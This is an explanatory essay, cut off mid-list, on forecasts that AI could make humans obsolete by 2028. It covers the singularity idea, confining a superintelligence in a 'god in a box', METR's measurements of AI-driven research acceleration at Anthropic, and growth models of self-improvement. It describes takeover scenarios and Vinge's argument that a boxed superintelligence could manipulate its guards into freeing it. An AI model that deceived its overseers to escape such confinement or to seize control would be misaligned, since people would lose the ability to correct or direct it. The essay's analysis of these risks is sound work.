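# Could AI make humans obsolete within two years? The arguments for a sudden takeoff and for gradual change

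## What the claim of human obsolescence within two years says

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence means that people are no longer needed to produce goods and services or to decide what happens. Some researchers and forecasters think AI could cause this by around the end of 2028. They expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Other researchers also expect quick progress, but think scarce computer chips, slow experiments and the ordinary pace of firms and governments will spread the change over many years.

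For a long time the idea was confined to science fiction and the work of a few mathematicians. By August 2026, AI laboratories and investors were increasingly organising around the possibility of self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). It also reported that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had left the company to lead OpenAI's work on self-improving AI. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

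### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is a second-hand account. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend and colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at x = 0.) Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, which doesn't mention thinking machines. In his own 1955 essay for Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann wrote about a different limit, that industry was running out of the geographical and political room that had made its expansion safe.

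I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, brought machines into the argument with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and finished an amended draft in May 1964, according to a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John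 Good’s* omits that proviso but includes Good's claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because even if a machine can design a better machine, it remains open how much better the next one will be and how long the next round of design will take.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with von Neumann's term "singularity". Vinge thought von Neumann was still describing normal progress. For Vinge, the essential element was intelligence greater than human. Without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is not far from what some gradualists now forecast. Vinge expected the change to be fast by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works,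 while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from animals, and Vinge imagined the human era ending within a month or two of their arrival, or within a day or two.

Vinge also gave a date range, based largely on the steady growth of computer power. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He was that specific because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century, but none was.

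Since then, people have used the word "singularity" without tying it to any test. In June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), said that humanity was "past the event horizon" (the point of no return around a black hole) and that "the takeoff has started". By August 2026, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Altman believed that the singularity had arrived. Then, on a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). If the word has one meaning, the December statement contradicts the August belief. The Week also reports that Elon Musk has announced the singularity, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity in its "foothills", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismisses the talk as "made up". As Sanders notes,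 there is no agreed threshold or set date, so anyone who wants to check a claim about the next two years needs other terms.

### Two meanings of "god in a box"

The phrase "god in a box" is common in this debate, and people also use it in different ways. Some mean a superintelligence that its makers confine for safety. Envisioning's glossary entry *God in a Box* lists the usual measures: narrow, monitored communication channels, no access to the internet or physical systems, and human review of every response before anyone acts on it. The makers hope to get the machine's solutions without giving it the means to pursue its own goals.

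Envisioning dates the phrase to 2012 but offers no evidence, so its origin is unclear. The proposal itself is certainly older. Vinge attributes a version to the engineer Eric Drexler and rejects it by asking the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the guards' time, and within a few years of their own time the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

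Other people use the phrase, or the idea behind it, to mean that a single AI system of overwhelming ability will emerge on one developer's computers while the world outside is still much the same. The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with such a story, about a group called the Omega Team inside a company. *AGI achieved internally* (2023) retells it with OpenAI or Google DeepMind in place of the Omega Team.

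Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, has presented this picture as a forecast. He is the lead author of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of a sudden takeoff. He described "a corporation within a corporation" to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). It would be made up entirely of AIs that run experiments and manage one another while the human staff watch the numbers go up on their screens. Douthat called what might come out of it "some kind of machine god".

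A developer could own such a system and also lock it up, in which case both meanings apply. But the argument about obsolescence depends on how far ahead the system is, and whether it is locked up matters only for what happens next. The argument supposes that the system is far more capable than anything else that exists, while laws, companies and armies are still set up as if there were no such system.

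In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes the religious language and the story that "God-like" superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep people safe from it. A superintelligence could also be a group. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a path on which many agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks) coordinate until together they can do what none could do alone, much as a research institute can handle problems too broad for one scholar.

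### Fast progress, a jump, and a changed world

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff of about two years or less counts as sudden. People who argue about takeoff often fail to distinguish the claims that AI will improve quickly, that it will improve in a jump, and that the rest of the world will change quickly as a result. Someone can believe any one of these claims without believing the others.

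AI can improve quickly without a sudden jump. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which the leading AI systems succeed half the time. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies a quantity by about 11, every four months by 64, and every three months by 256. All of these are smooth curves, whereas a jump would bring several years of expected progress between one model and the next.

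Recursive self-improvement might not involve a jump either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants that it is "not technically one singular moment", but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. Also, if a developer keeps its best systems to itself for half a year before releasing them, progress that its own staff saw as gradual will look sudden to everyone else.

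How quickly the world would change is a separate question. Altman wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had started, but also that robots were not yet walking the streets and that most people were not talking to AI all day. Douthat and Kokotajlo disagreed about the speed of change even after assuming, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence had worked out the best way to build a robot plumber. Douthat would bet on five to ten years before large numbers of factories were producing them, because humans would still control the land and the supply chains. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but guessed that it would go substantially faster. He predicted that the superintelligences would tell the president they could do it in a year if the government cut the red tape, and that the president would listen because of concern about China.

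### Obsolete in what sense, and by when

The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* describes a scenario in which people are "obsolete as workers, creators, and decision makers". That phrase contains an economic claim and a political one.

In the economic sense, people are obsolete when goods and services can be produced without their labour. When machines took over jobs in the past, the economy grew richer and displaced workers moved into new kinds of work. Kokotajlo argues that AGI could do any new jobs as well. People need not be poor in such an economy. He expects output to boom, and imagines companies and governments buying off protesters with handouts.

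In the political sense, people are obsolete when decisions no longer depend on them. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo recorded in September 2025, described the worry that with only a handful of superintelligent systems in the world, "those few minds will effectively control everything", from robot armies to the information that people see. A small group of humans might also hold that control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls the AI as separate dangers, but most people could lose about as much influence either way.

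One kind of obsolescence can lead to the other. Vinge repeats Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer need citizens. But either kind can also occur without the other. A population living on handouts might still vote its government out of office. Or machines might make the decisions while people do the manual work. Kokotajlo's account has a phase rather like this, in which the superintelligences still need human labour to build their factories. Mowshowitz distinguishes the "Point of No Return", when human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, from a visible takeover in which the AIs are clearly in charge. On that view, political obsolescence could arrive while most people still had jobs, and without their noticing.

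"Within two years" can also be read in two ways. It can mean by the end of 2028, about two years from December 2026, or it can mean within two years of AI taking over AI research. A convenient starting point for the second reading is the arrival of what the AI Futures Project calls a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They expect to see one in 2027.

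Suppose they are right and it arrives in December 2027. The claim about 2028 then leaves one year for everything else that has to happen, and the claim about the interval leaves two, until December 2029. If it arrives in 2040 instead, the claim about 2028 will be false, but the claim about the interval could still come true. So even a very good argument that 2028 is too early does not show that the change will be gradual when it comes.

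Lifland and colleagues also assume that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, but this assumption might not hold. In the December podcast, Altman said that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go. If governments imposed such limits, the forecast could fail even if no one had refuted its reasoning.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a sudden takeoff that ends in human obsolescence runs as follows.

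1. AI comes to do AI research, with little or no help from people.
2. The improvement feeds itself: better AI does better research, and each advance brings the next one sooner.
3. Scarce inputs, such as chips, electricity, money and time for experiments, do not stop this process or slow it much.
4. One system gets far ahead of all the others.
5. Its abilities reach the physical economy quickly.
6. People then have no necessary role in production or in decisions.

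The first premise requires more than AI that helps researchers. In the 2025 essay, Altman reported that scientists were already two or three times more productive with AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code without human involvement. Fortune (2025) highlighted the passage. Good's argument covers the first two premises but not the third. The fourth is the god in a box, a superintelligence still confined to a data centre. The last two concern effects outside the data centre, which much of the writing about superintelligence does not address.

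This route to obsolescence has six premises. If someone gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each it is 53%, and at 50% each it is under 2%. These figures are only illustrations, and they apply only to this route. Some premises matter less than others for the conclusion. If no system gets far ahead, a dozen rival superintelligences could still put people out of work as thoroughly as a single one could, and the main difference would be who holds power afterwards. Political obsolescence might also come before the factories.

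Supporters of the gradual view deny one or more of the premises, though not all the same ones. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the first step of the argument. Training has made models much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but Salvaggio sees no reason to infer that they have the other abilities research takes, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, objects to how the argument treats scarce inputs and the physical economy. He points out that making a chip takes three months and shipping goods cheaply from China by boat takes three weeks, and that greater intelligence does not shorten either. Participants in Epoch AI's podcast debate *Disagreements on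 AGI timelines* want to replace the story of a "single AGI" with one about economic forces and many decentralised agents. Douthat doubts that the physical economy would follow quickly. Altman's essay is hard to reconcile with the claim that people end up with no role, since he expects one person to get far more done in 2030 than in 2020 and experts to keep outperforming novices.

Most of these people still expect AI to change a great deal. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu treat the idea of an intelligence explosion as misleading, but spend much of the conversation on explosive economic growth. Altman expects the 2030s to be "wildly different from any time that has come before", even if people still love their families and swim in lakes. Williams leans towards the sceptics and counts among them Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist known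 for viewing AI as a normal technology. Williams concludes that their best arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the change but not on its direction. Hotz is certain that there will be no hard takeoff, but thinks that machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably be humanity's successor species in the long run.

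## Whether AI can do AI research by itself

The first premise is that AI comes to do AI research with little or no help from people. As of November 2026 this had not happened, even at Anthropic. METR had just had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and thought AI was the main reason.

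### The parts of the job

A researcher who wants to improve a language model starts with an idea, such as a change to how the model learns. Somebody writes the code to test it. The test runs on the company's chips for hours or weeks, and somebody restarts it when it crashes. Somebody then reads the results, decides whether the idea worked, and chooses what to try next.

AI has progressed furthest in writing code. It now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Alphabet says it writes half of the new code at Google. These figures don't measure how much of the work AI does, because they leave out the time engineers spend writing instructions, reading the code that comes back and returning it for repair.

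It is hard to measure how much time AI saves. In an experiment in early 2025, METR (2026) found that software tasks took developers 19% longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR later repeated the experiment and thinks that AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. For the second experiment, it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) working at once.

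Most of the evidence about experiments comes from the people who run them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays what one Anthropic researcher told METR. The researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI they test many more ideas.

AI does worst at choosing the questions and judging the answers. METR updated its public measurements on November 20 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for publicly available models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes continued exponential progress in some abilities and weaker results on tasks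 that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is its own researchers' job, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The way developers train models probably explains why they are better at code and mathematics than at choosing research directions. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. Nobody has a quick automatic way to check whether a research direction was worth choosing, and finding out may take a year.

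But AI can speed up research without good taste in problems, as long as people who have it choose the questions and let the machines do the rest. In May, METR (2026) made a similar point about an earlier Anthropic risk report, objecting that the company had argued about full automation and missed the possibility that AI would accelerate research substantially before then. Tests on separate tasks can't settle whether this will happen, because they don't measure the pace of research as a whole.

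### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to measure that pace from inside the company. METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, which METR needed mostly to analyse the data. METR saw the unreleased models' scores but did not try the models itself.

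Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said that a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, though METR was allowed to disclose the removals. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as Brinsa notes, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

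METR found the redacted evidence more informative than the visible evidence. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR was about how to put it together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), takes METR to mean that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the visible evidence. Given METR's caveats, the redacted evidence may support the conclusion without supporting it strongly.

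METR also disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### What "twice as fast" measures

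The main public number comes from an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score, because a single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index for this reason, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scores now rise by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), so the earlier rate would have been about 15 points a year.

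The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate depends on this assumption because a point on the index has no natural size, so nobody can directly compare the step from 140 to 150 with the step from 150 to 160. Recent models have begun to pass the hardest tasks, so they seem to have improved more if an analyst assumes that those tasks lie far apart in difficulty than if they lie close together.

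METR also repeated the calculation with every developer's models included and got 1.4. It suggests two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and undermine the headline figure, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Another question is whether progress has sped up or only jumped once. Anthropic's Mythos models are a larger family than its Opus models, and anyone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos brought a single jump while the underlying pace stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's chart with the help of an AI model and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress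 at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. The distinction matters for any forecast because a faster pace adds to the lead every month, whereas a jump adds to it only once.

All of these figures concern "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR contrasts them with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Similarly, a separate analysis by Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories have explicitly tried to improve. So the doubling may be real even if models have barely improved at the kind of research judgement that looked weak in METR's November tests.

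### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

The first premise holds only if AI is what made the company faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress now runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate.

METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR confidently ruled out one other explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster.

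But training is only one use of chips. Laboratories also need them for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% credits AI with work that these research chips did. The argument starts from an incentive. If AI lets researchers produce several times as many ideas worth testing, the company has good reason to devote several times as much computing power to testing them. Tadepalli uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which

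software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

"Labour" here includes work by people and by AI. If labour and research compute have grown by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and compute supplies the rest. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. This is a rough version of the calculation, but it agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

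It seems fair to give AI some credit for the past increase in chips too, since there would have been less point in adding them without enough ideas to test. But this doesn't help much with prediction, because if each round of improvement needs many more chips, AI is not improving itself by its own work alone.

### A threshold at two

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

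In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said that the overall factor plausibly did exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR also thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, and it found that the public report understated the acceleration.

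The error ranges are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic was technically entitled to write "not yet", but "roughly two" would have been more informative. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

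### Coding speed and research speed

Staff at Anthropic report gains much larger than a factor of two. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures could be right, because faster work does not speed up progress by the same factor.

Take a research project that needs five weeks of coding and five weeks of everything else, such as deciding what to test, waiting for experiments and arguing about the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes five weeks. The whole goes at most twice as fast, however good the coding gets. The general rule, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is

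speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. For a tenfold speed-up of the whole, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, and at exactly 90% it would have to do its part in no time at all.

When coding takes less time, researchers run experiments they would once have skipped. The rule assumes they keep doing the same project in the same way, so the real gain can be larger than the rule allows. How much larger depends on whether the additional ideas are any good, since the extra experiments can all fail.

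Cotra asks how much faster people must be working if overall progress has doubled. Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. Suppose that each used to supply half. If training compute grows no faster than before, the algorithmic half has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips stay the same, labour has to grow by the square of the gain, which is 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times. This means each researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

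Cotra notes that the result is surprisingly close to the 12 in the staff polls. But the estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, and 80% of the extra attributed to AI, the same steps give a labour gain of about 2.7, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli's point about research chips would also lower the estimate. If the chips grew along with the labour, tripling algorithmic progress would need only a tripling of each, whereas Cotra's version needs nine times the labour.

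The polls can't show which of these numbers is right, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In its May review, METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic had also claimed that Mythos made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read straightforwardly, this means the company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. People who feel four times faster may be thinking of the tasks that AI does well and overlooking the rest of their work.

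### Delegated tasks and automated research

Arvind Narayanan, who views AI as a normal technology, argued in September 2026 that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a process and doesn't necessarily speed up progress. A laboratory can hand every task to AI and still depend on people to decide which tasks to hand over, notice when a result looks wrong and fit the pieces together. Work may then have to wait for those people, since a researcher who receives forty finished experiments still has to read forty sets of results.

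The second half of the argument now has a serious answer. METR looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than counting tasks, and found that the improvement was accelerating. Delegating work to AI does not necessarily speed up progress, but it probably has at Anthropic, at least on problems that a machine can grade. The first half still stands, because METR's account is mainly about AI that helps people do research, and none of its published findings describe a laboratory that runs without people.

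Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its internal research. Todd projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The problem with this extrapolation is that staff hand over the easy work first. The remaining work is likely to require choices and judgment, which models handled less well than coding in METR's November tests.

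Both sides can use Amdahl's law, under which the work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research goes ten times as fast, because people still do the last tenth at their old pace. If AI then takes over nine tenths of what remains, research goes a hundred times as fast, so most of the gain comes at the end. A long period of modest speed-ups is therefore poor evidence that a large one isn't coming, but it is equally poor evidence that AI will automate the last tenth as easily as the first.

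Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" in more autonomous work, which METR took to suggest that significant contributions could come soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who spoke to MIT Technology Review about the November 20 update, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and wanted much more work on measuring them.

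Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner, because AI is better at the work and improving faster than Davidson had realised. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after that, and thinks this "could go either way".

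## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade out

Suppose AI comes to do all of its own research. Better AI can then do more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, which slows progress. The second premise, that each advance brings the next one sooner, holds only if the speedup outweighs the slowdown. Good took this for granted in 1965. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea still rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

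Economists have an equation that shows what to measure to determine whether self-improvement would speed up or fade out. Its simplest form assumes that a shortage of chips never slows research.

### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let S be research effort, meaning roughly how many researchers are at work. The equation is

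dA/dt = c · S^λ · A^(1−β).

The left side is the amount by which efficiency grows per unit of time, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because they get in each other's way and some discover the same thing.

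The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · S^λ · A^(−β). If β = 1, the growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve halves each time efficiency doubles.

The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe a whole economy. If the population stays constant in that economy, growth gradually slows, because better technology does not by itself supply more researchers. With AI it does. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So once AI does all the research, S grows in proportion to A, and

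growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. This would be a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long, so growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last.

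For example, if λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. That factor is 0.79 at r = 1.5 and 1.35 at r = 0.7.

| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Time for five doublings | Growth in efficiency after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 20 months | about 190-fold |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months | 16-fold |
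| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months | about 8-fold |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. In this example, they fit into two years only if r is well above 1. An r just above the threshold of 1 shortens the time only slightly. At r = 1.07, growth in theory accelerates forever, but five doublings still take 27 months, compared with 30 months under steady exponential growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about a 2026 model of feedback loops in research and the wider economy, warns that an explosion may take many decades when the feedback is only just strong enough to cause one.

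The starting pace matters about as much as r. If the first doubling takes nine months, five doublings take 30 months even at r = 1.5. If the first doubling takes two months, five doublings take only 20 months at r = 0.7, and the slowdown comes too late to make a two-year forecast wrong. An r below 1 therefore means that self-improvement would fade, but not necessarily before the end of 2028.

The size of λ also matters, because the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. At r = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, five doublings take 24 months instead of 20. λ could easily be this low when the researchers are thousands of copies of one model, since they are likely to have many of the same ideas. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that more agents and more computing power bring more "loss and repetition". In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality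 of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research.

### What the past suggests about r

Nobody has yet watched AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so estimates of r come from years when people did the research. The method follows from the equation. If efficiency has grown at a constant rate, then c · S^λ · A^(−β) has stayed constant, which requires λ times the growth rate of S to equal β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

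r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort).

For example, if efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, made this comparison with data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

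Other researchers have since made their own estimates, which Tadepalli (2026) collects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess in 2024. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used computer vision, a field with long records of how much computing power a given score requires. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for vision and language models, and Tadepalli adds a new one based mainly on the cost of running language models.

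| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

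Most of the central values are above 1, but the ranges are too wide to help much with a forecast. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 gives five doublings in 24 months. The same five doublings take 14 months at the high end of their range and 49 years at the low end.

The range is wide partly because it isn't clear whom to count as a researcher. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at the leading laboratories, which have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Dividing Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth by that slower rate would raise r from 1.07 to 4.4. Counting the chips used for experiments as part of research effort would lower r to 0.8.

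Measures of efficiency growth disagree even more. Tadepalli combines four:

- the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which falls by a factor of 3.2 a year;
- the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level, which halves every 8.4 months;
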